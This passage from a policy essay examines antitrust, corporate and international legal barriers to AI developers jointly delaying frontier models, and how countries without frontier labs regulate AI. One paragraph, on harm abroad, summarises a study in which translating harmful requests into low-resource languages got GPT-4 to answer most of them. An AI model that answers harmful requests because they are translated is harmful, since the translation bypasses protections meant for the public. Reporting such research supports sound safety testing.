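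Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had found a remedy. The legal risk would be small if each company decided for itself whether to stop, and greatest if the companies made a formal agreement. They could also sign separate contracts with one auditor, who would run the tests and announce the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

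Developers will trust a pause only if it has clear terms, inspections and penalties for cheating. These features also make the pause easier to prosecute, because a plaintiff could use all of them to prove that an agreement existed.

A safety defence might not help. In 1978 a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price told the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence, saying that Congress had chosen competition and that courts could not excuse an agreement because competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a judge might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, since most of the possible victims aren't customers of the companies. But few company lawyers would want to test this. A losing defendant pays triple damages, and state attorneys general, whose independence is useful for enforcing safety laws, can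 sue even if the federal government approves of the delay.

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action, saying that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They treat the essay and the replies to it as an agreement. Their case looks weak on the known facts, because chief executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to do anything, and Altman's clearest promise concerned evaluators. The case would be much stronger if the companies signed a document with dates in it.

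Altman said the companies can start working to give the public more confidence without waiting for an exemption. He is probably right about evaluators, since each company can invite them on its own. Deeper cooperation is harder, even when nobody proposes a pause. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers do not let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems.

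### What exemption would be enough

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That would let the companies discuss a delay, but they would need further legal protection to carry one out. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. New guidance from the two agencies would reassure the companies about federal prosecutors, but subscribers and states could still sue.

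A U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks comes closer. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements to delay the training, use or release of AI in order to reduce certain security risks. These include autonomous self-improvement that could lead to a loss of control, so the bill could cover a 75-day wait. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department, naming the risk and describing the delay, and the department would keep the notice secret.

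The exemption is a defence in court, so the companies could still be sued and would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Only an insubstantial part of the agreement could serve another aim. The companies would struggle to prove this if a delay also saved one of them a billion dollars in compute or spoiled a rival's product launch. The Attorney General could also ask a judge to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk. The bill's list of risks includes dangerous AI from countries such as China, so an administration that disliked the slowdown could argue that it helped Chinese developers catch up.

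The bill bars companies from using its information-sharing exemption to fix prices or divide up markets, but it doesn't repeat this ban for agreements to delay. The exclusive-purpose test should catch most abuses, though an explicit ban would be safer.

According to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. Josh Hawley, a Republican on the committee, has since said there is "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. In the liberal Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request a ruse, and the conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses them of wanting to "form a cartel".

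The President could act without Congress under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants an antitrust defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the Trump administration does not want to help the developers.

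### Whether directors can choose to wait

American company law gives directors some room to agree to a slowdown. Courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith, so the board of an ordinary company could defend a short delay as a way to avoid lawsuits and protect its reputation. The board would have a weaker defense if it admitted that the delay would permanently cost shareholders money.

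A public benefit corporation has more freedom to slow down, because its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and Musk's xAI was one until 2024. Anthropic also created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its board. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, which promised Delaware's attorney general in 2025 that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. At Google and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes and could choose to wait even if other shareholders objected.

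Corporate structures such as the benefit corporation and the non-profit board allow directors to delay, but give nobody outside the company a way to force them to. Delaware lets only shareholders sue a benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. A board may also have to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

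Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and announced the delays eleven days later. Parekh reports that the share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a delay of a year.

### The European Union

An exemption from American antitrust law would not protect the companies in Europe. EU competition law applies to an agreement signed in San Francisco if the companies carry it out in the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow down fits this description well. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, so a developer with $30 billion in turnover could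 owe up to $3 billion. That is more than three times the AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models.

The closest precedent concerns diesel cars. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding on a system that cleans exhaust gases with a liquid called AdBlue. Daimler took part but escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The three companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and each knew that the others would not clean the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development, without any price fixing or division of customers. American prosecutors had brought a similar case in 1969 against carmakers accused of jointly delaying pollution controls.

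Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. The developers could raise this difference under the third paragraph of Article 101, which exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave some competition in the market. The developers could meet the last two conditions if the wait is short and they still compete on price and quality. The first would be harder to meet, because they would have to argue that slower research is a form of progress.

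In the EU, developers who agreed to slow down could best defend their agreement by citing a 1999 decision on washing machines. The European Commission exempted an agreement by nearly all the manufacturers in Europe to stop making the least efficient models from the ban on anticompetitive agreements. Customers had less choice, but they saved electricity and everyone had cleaner air. A safer AI model could count as a similar benefit if the developers could show that the delay had made it safer.

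The Commission stopped granting exemptions of this kind in 2004, and companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions. Constantin goes slightly too far in concluding that Europe has no waiver to grant, and that the only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can still declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, and it can send companies informal guidance on a new question. Neither requires new legislation, so the EU could give the developers some protection faster than Congress could. But the Commission would have to be willing, and it could hardly approve a wait without seeing the terms.

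In Europe too, a legal duty to wait would raise fewer competition-law problems than a voluntary agreement, since companies don't breach Article 101 when a law leaves them no choice. To impose that duty, the EU would have to amend the AI Act to cover research before a model's release. Company structure is not a major obstacle, because French law lets a company such as Mistral write a social mission into its statutes, and foundations have controlled large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for decades. But Mistral is behind the American leaders, and its investors funded it to catch up.

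### China

Chinese law also forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology, but it allows broader exceptions. The Anti-Monopoly Law exempts some agreements that serve the public interest, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can add further exemptions. If the leadership wanted its developers to wait, a subscriber's lawsuit would not prevent them from doing so.

Chinese developers would need a clear instruction from the government, because different parts of it can want different things. In 2025 Chinese leaders told manufacturers to end ruinous price wars. That December, leading producers of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, set up a joint company to reduce the industry's surplus capacity. A month later the market regulator summoned them and warned them not to agree on output or prices. AI developers who coordinated a delay after a vague speech about safety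 might get a similar warning.

The number of laboratories is a bigger problem. Amodei's plan needs the agreement of about five American companies. China has Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Tencent in Shenzhen, ByteDance, Zhipu and Moonshot in Beijing, and others in Shanghai, and local governments compete to support them. In March 2025, Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Officials in a city that has paid to attract a laboratory want products and jobs from it, and they might not look hard for violations of an agreement to wait. The central government could put evaluators inside each company, as Amodei proposes, but the evaluators would need protection from local officials as well as from managers.

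A waiting period also depends on the developer's control over the model. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so a competitor can use a new model for its own research the day it is released. A Chinese rule would have to delay publication as well as internal use, and it could not delay the use of weights people had already downloaded.

Chinese leaders have little reason to slow down first while their developers are behind. Amodei thinks the American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and six waits of 75 days would take longer than that. Each government would therefore want proof that the other country's developers were waiting too. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has agreed with China for reporting AI incidents. American officials could use it to warn the Chinese government of an accident, but it would not show whether an American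 laboratory was using a model to help build its successor.

### India

India's government can already grant roughly the waiver that Amodei requested. The Competition Act of 2002 presumes that agreements to limit technical development are harmful, but it lets the government exempt a class of businesses in the public interest. The government has done so several times for shipping companies that share vessels, and it could exempt AI developers in the same way without a new law.

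The exemption would matter little, because no Indian developer is near the frontier. Indian companies are mainly concerned with when they can use American models, which depends on the kind of delay. Under Amodei's speed limit, Anthropic could sell a new model to a bank in Mumbai on the first day while its own researchers waited 75 days to use it. If developers jointly delayed releases, the bank would have to wait. Anthropic's voluntary measures include both kinds of delay, since it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. If American developers gave a few domestic partners early access during such a pause, Indian software companies would have to compete with firms that already had the model.

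Indian businesses have seen how quickly a foreign supplier can cut them off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara lost access to its email and data, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days.

India's competition authority can investigate foreign agreements that affect Indian markets, and it has fined Google. But it can't make an American company release a model, and a fine for delaying a dangerous one would be perverse. The government would do better to offer support for a delay in return for a promise that Indian customers will get access at the same time as American ones. India is one of the largest markets for AI chatbots, so the developers would have some reason to agree.

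### The Gulf

Neither the pursuit of profit nor competition law would prevent Gulf developers from slowing down. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Humain, could order it to slow down as easily as the Saudi energy ministry changed Aramco's plans, and Saudi and Emirati competition laws allow exemptions for state companies. A ruler who owns the company doesn't need the permission that a public benefit corporation gives its directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

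But the Gulf states invested in AI to catch up. Humain's chief executive has said he wants it to become the world's third-largest AI provider, behind those of the United States and China. A 75-day wait by the leaders would give such a company a chance to close the gap. Abu Dhabi's interests are more mixed, because MGX owns shares in three of the leading American laboratories. Abu Dhabi might accept a delay that made those shares safer, but MGX, as a minority shareholder, cannot order the laboratories to adopt one.

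For decades, Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed with rival oil exporters in OPEC to limit production. Members often exceeded their quotas, so OPEC came to rely on outside estimates of how much each one pumped, a job rather like that of an embedded evaluator. Quotas also caused disputes with members that had paid for new capacity. In July 2021 the UAE blocked an agreement between OPEC and its partners until they raised the baseline used to calculate its quota. A country that had just built a one-gigawatt data centre could make the same complaint about a limit on training. Delay may also hurt AI developers more than oil producers, because oil left in the ground can still be sold later, while an AI model loses much of its value within a year.

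American law treats restraint agreed by governments very differently from restraint agreed by private companies. When a trade union sued OPEC for fixing prices, an American appeals court refused in 1981 to hear the case, because it would have had to judge the acts of foreign governments. Private laboratories in San Francisco have no such protection. The Schiff–Banks bill would give them some, but it does not cover foreign powers, which in American law include bodies that a foreign government directs and controls. Humain could therefore probably not join an American agreement under the bill's exemption, even if the crown prince wanted it to.

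## Whether transfer matters when the leading developers are American

If the American developers agreed to slow down, new models would reach Delhi and Riyadh later too, whatever Indian or Saudi law required. Most safety measures that change a model before its release also affect users abroad. When an American verifier finds a dangerous ability and the developer removes it, a hospital in Mumbai gets the safer model as well. So American rules may only need to fit American institutions, while other governments regulate how people use the models.

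The leading AI developers are mostly American. Brookings' *Middle-power AI agency* cites an estimate that private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure. This comparison leaves out government money, which matters more in China. No developer outside these two countries is at the frontier.

### The case for governing use

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks safety advocates in "middle powers" have wasted their effort trying to change how American and Chinese companies build models (*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, 2026). Middle powers are countries with some economic or political weight but no frontier developer. His main example is the EU's AI Act. He accepts that its rules on general-purpose models are better than the rest of the law, and that the Code of Practice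 implements them well. But he expects that if a rule became a serious burden, the developer would ask the US government for help and the EU would give way. He also doubts that the European rules reveal much more than California's SB 53 does.

He contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Mid-level officials could negotiate that kind of law quietly, and companies had built their compliance systems before the opposition organised. Governments now treat AI as a strategic matter, so nobody can regulate American developers unnoticed. He also sees drawbacks in trying to regulate them. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European, and a government that uses its bargaining power on frontier models has less left for its own needs.

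Leicht would rather have these governments defend against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, protect their economies, and keep new technology from setting off wars. Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They need access to the best models to do this, and Leicht suggests in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that they offer land, electricity or money for American data centres in exchange.

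Leicht is convincing about the limits of most governments' power. India's attempt to require permission for new models lasted two weeks. But governing how AI is used also requires institutions. Suppose the hospital in Mumbai lets an American model run the drug trial in Weil's example. India can require the hospital to test the system, report injuries and compensate the volunteers, but each of these duties depends on Indian regulators or courts. A government that takes Leicht's advice still has to ask whether an American rule for hospitals or banks, rather than for developers, would work in its country.

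### Harm abroad and changes of policy in Washington

American rules protect foreigners mostly as a side effect. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't exclude deaths in India, but California keeps incident reports confidential, so a hospital there might never learn of an incident involving the model it uses.

American tests may also miss problems that appear elsewhere. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried each request in several of these languages, GPT-4 gave useful answers to 79 percent of them, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Developers have had three years to improve on this, but an American verifier still has more reason to test a model in English than in Marathi.

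Leicht makes the broader point that a model can be safe and do what its owner wants, yet still help a criminal in another country or put a foreign exporter out of business. He concludes that other countries should prepare for such harm. Someone who thinks developers could prevent some of it would also want those countries to have some influence over the developers.

If a foreign government such as India's relies on American safety rules, it has no say when the United States changes them. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required American developers to report large training runs. The FRONTIER Act would probably override the main parts of three state laws.

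Access to the models is just as uncertain. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model to strengthen their cyber defences. According to Leicht, the first list included no company or government outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to add to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that in June Anthropic had to switch off its strongest models for every customer to comply with a Commerce Department order.

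Shutting down a model that really is dangerous protects foreigners as well, but they have no part in the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge an emergency order in court, while a foreign hospital that relied on the model would have no obvious way to be heard. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break a promise of access tied to a data centre abroad. That may be true in an ordinary trade dispute, but the June shutdown affected every customer, including those in countries that host American data centres.

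### Chinese models that anyone can download

American law cannot make a laboratory in Hangzhou test a model before publishing its weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many models, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, some months behind the best American models. A dangerous ability that American developers had removed from their own products could therefore soon appear in a Chinese model that anyone can download for free. American export controls may delay this by limiting Chinese laboratories' access to chips, but they don't require the laboratories to test the finished model.

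Governments outside the US have already had to decide what to do about Chinese models. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. The same day, India's technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers to keep users' data in the country. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on one of Alibaba's. American regulators had no role in how Alibaba trained or tested the original.

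European and Indian rules are not much better at controlling the laboratory. The AI Act covers an open-weight model that poses systemic risk if its developer offers it in Europe, but the Commission can't recall copies from private computers. A government can still regulate the cloud company that hosts the model, the business that modifies it and the hospital that uses it. Open-weight models are thus a good reason not to rely on American rules alone, and also a reason to focus on use, as Leicht does.

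How long this will matter is uncertain. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* contrasts a future in which a few frontier laboratories pull far ahead with one in which open models remain good enough for most purposes. American rules would cover more of the danger in the first future. Leicht expects the gap to widen, because frontier training is getting more expensive, and says Chinese companies seem to be giving up open release. But a shortage of chips may hold followers back less than he assumed, because frontier training can also get cheaper. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

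### What twenty governments have written

Schwab and colleagues examined what governments without a frontier developer have actually adopted. They chose twenty jurisdictions where, by outside estimates, no local company had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. These were the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, Israel, the UAE, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

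- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious incident
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses, abilities or outcomes, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official texts, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or dealt with risks specific to it. For each relevant section, they recorded who had the duty, whether the document was binding and how firm the wording was. They recorded a rule as absent only after a full search. A language model helped to extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original. An outside expert reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. They ended up with 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

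Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. The count in the paper's conclusion is fifteen, apparently because it leaves out the EU law that applies in Germany. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Chile counts as covering three areas only because of a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

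The gap between coverage and binding force is widest in evaluation. Of 136 evaluation provisions, six are binding, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The detailed findings list one possible exception, Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, but it only directs companies to try to have "high-impact" AI certified. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

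The prohibitions follow the same pattern. Ninety of the 127 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern harmful results. Officials can test a system for a forbidden ability before release, but they can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Schwab and colleagues point out that these governments have already done what Leicht recommends, since most of their rules apply to the companies, platforms and public bodies that use AI.

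India and the UAE have put their effort into different areas:

| | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions in all four areas | 20 | 32 |
| Binding provisions | 1 | 2, both in Dubai's financial free zone |
| Provisions on assessing systemic risk | 1 | 2 |
| Provisions on reporting serious incidents | 5 | 0 |
| Prohibitions on what a system can do | 3 | 10 |

India's one binding document is a set of February 2026 rules for online intermediaries such as social networks. These intermediaries must report certain offences and can lose their legal immunity if they fail to act. None of India's five reporting provisions applies to model developers. A committee of India's central bank has proposed adversarial testing and independent audits of AI in finance, which could put pressure on developers through their customers, but the bank has not made these proposals binding.

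Most of the sample's prohibitions concerning loss of control are Emirati. One is a principle, from non-binding ethics guidelines, that AI systems should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The UAE also has two of the four specialised AI bodies with enforcement powers. The other two are the EU's AI Office and a Kenyan office proposed in a bill. One of the Emirati bodies, the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, dates from June 2026.

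The most effective Emirati rule may be the central bank's February 2026 guidance, which expects qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of a bank's AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not legally binding, but an expert who reviewed the findings said that a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. An American developer that wanted Emirati banks as customers would probably have to cooperate with the reviewers. The UAE can therefore impose some checks on a foreign company without an AI statute or an independent court, though only for the risks that a bank supervisor cares about.

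The survey uses a sample chosen for variety, so its percentages don't describe the world as a whole, and it leaves out Saudi Arabia. Its definitions come largely from the EU and the OECD, which partly explains why the EU does so well. It counts documents without measuring whether anyone obeys them, and a detailed provision can count the same as a vague one. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order, although it has no legal force.

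The data also exclude court decisions and national security rules, so they would not include India's court-made doctrine of absolute liability. They would also leave out an Emirati security directive, even if it were the strictest AI rule in the country.

### Whether companies carry European rules abroad

The EU might still change American models through its market, a kind of influence the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product, though *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* notes that this works only if the product is hard to divide by market. Other governments may also copy the rule. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected both from parts of the EU's AI rules.

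Joel Christoph, whose 2026 essay Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks AI is easier to split by market than data processing was. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and handle personal data, and running a weaker set for other countries would have made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the developer has already paid for the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

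Schwab and colleagues also report that M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, concluded in 2025 that, by contrast, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will probably follow it worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

Whether one jurisdiction's rules protect people elsewhere depends on the measure. A developer that protects its weights from theft to satisfy the EU protects the same weights for everyone. If it retrains a model to remove knowledge about viruses, customers in India benefit too. But a developer can give a safety report only to EU regulators, and can switch the filters around a model on or off by country. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images, Elon Musk's company X said it would block its Grok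 chatbot from making certain pictures of real people where such pictures were illegal. A company can also withhold a model from Europe. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

When a developer tests its models for the EU, other governments still need to see the results. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, also by Christoph, describes the AI Act's duties as a pipeline. Evaluations produce claims about a model's risks, documentation lets others check those claims, and incident reports show where they were wrong. India would benefit only if it received the documents, but the Code does not require developers to publish them in full.

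Iradukunda suggests that other governments could use the EU's powers by recording AI incidents under the Code's categories of harm and sharing them with the AI Office, which can question a developer or restrict its model in Europe. India could do this with its planned incident database. Indian complaints could then reach a regulator that an American company has to answer, at least while it sells in Europe. But the AI Office is short of staff, and Iradukunda warns that the richer partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda.

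There is less evidence that governments are copying the law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and that Peru had already passed AI laws along European lines but lacked the means to enforce them. Canada's bill has since died. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had borrowed the AI Act's category of high-risk uses, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea comes closest with a compute threshold, but it is ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions.

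Opponents have different reasons for rejecting the European model. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that EU-style digital rules raise costs and hold back local companies in poorer countries. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) argues that great-power competition has reversed the EU's influence, since the EU itself has slowed implementation of its AI law and begun to promote AI. Almada's *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* points out that the AI Act relies on features of EU institutions and on compromises between European interests, so a country that copied the text would lack much of what makes it work. American proposals face the same obstacle when other countries adopt them.

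### Who is absent when governments write the rules

If American law protects foreigners only by accident and European law only in part, international agreements might fill the gap, but many of the countries that would need them have had little influence on their content. Schwab and colleagues report that Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) document how international bodies neglect the priorities of the "Global Majority", roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most promising response.

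The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on the subject. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, and most of the others were rich countries. No state from Africa or South Asia, including India, took part, and neither did the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the negotiations had ended. These absences may matter little for catastrophic risk, because the treaty covers AI systems in general and places no specific duties on developers of frontier models.

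Excluded countries sometimes succeed. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* describes how South Africa and the African Union got the principle of *ubuntu*, often translated as "I am because we are", into a declaration by the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies. But the declaration doesn't require any developer to do anything differently, and getting a principle into a declaration is much easier than imposing a duty on an American company.

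Regional bodies have also developed their own approaches. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024. The African Union produced 99 of them, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN 85, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC 72 and the G20 71. The researchers used a language model for the first sorting by theme, then checked the quotations, developed the themes and mapped how they connect.

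All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, climate and gender equality, but proposed different tools. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules and products, while the African Union wants training data that represents African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different institutions can achieve similar results.

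That is close to the idea of a substitute, and it is a useful warning against treating every departure from American or European law as a failure. But official documents, some of them press releases, can show that governments share an aim without showing that their tools work equally well. A promise to collect better data may reduce bias, but a regulator can't enforce it if a developer ignores it. None of the ten themes is specifically about catastrophic risk, so this agreement offers little help to a government that wants to keep a model from teaching people to make viruses.
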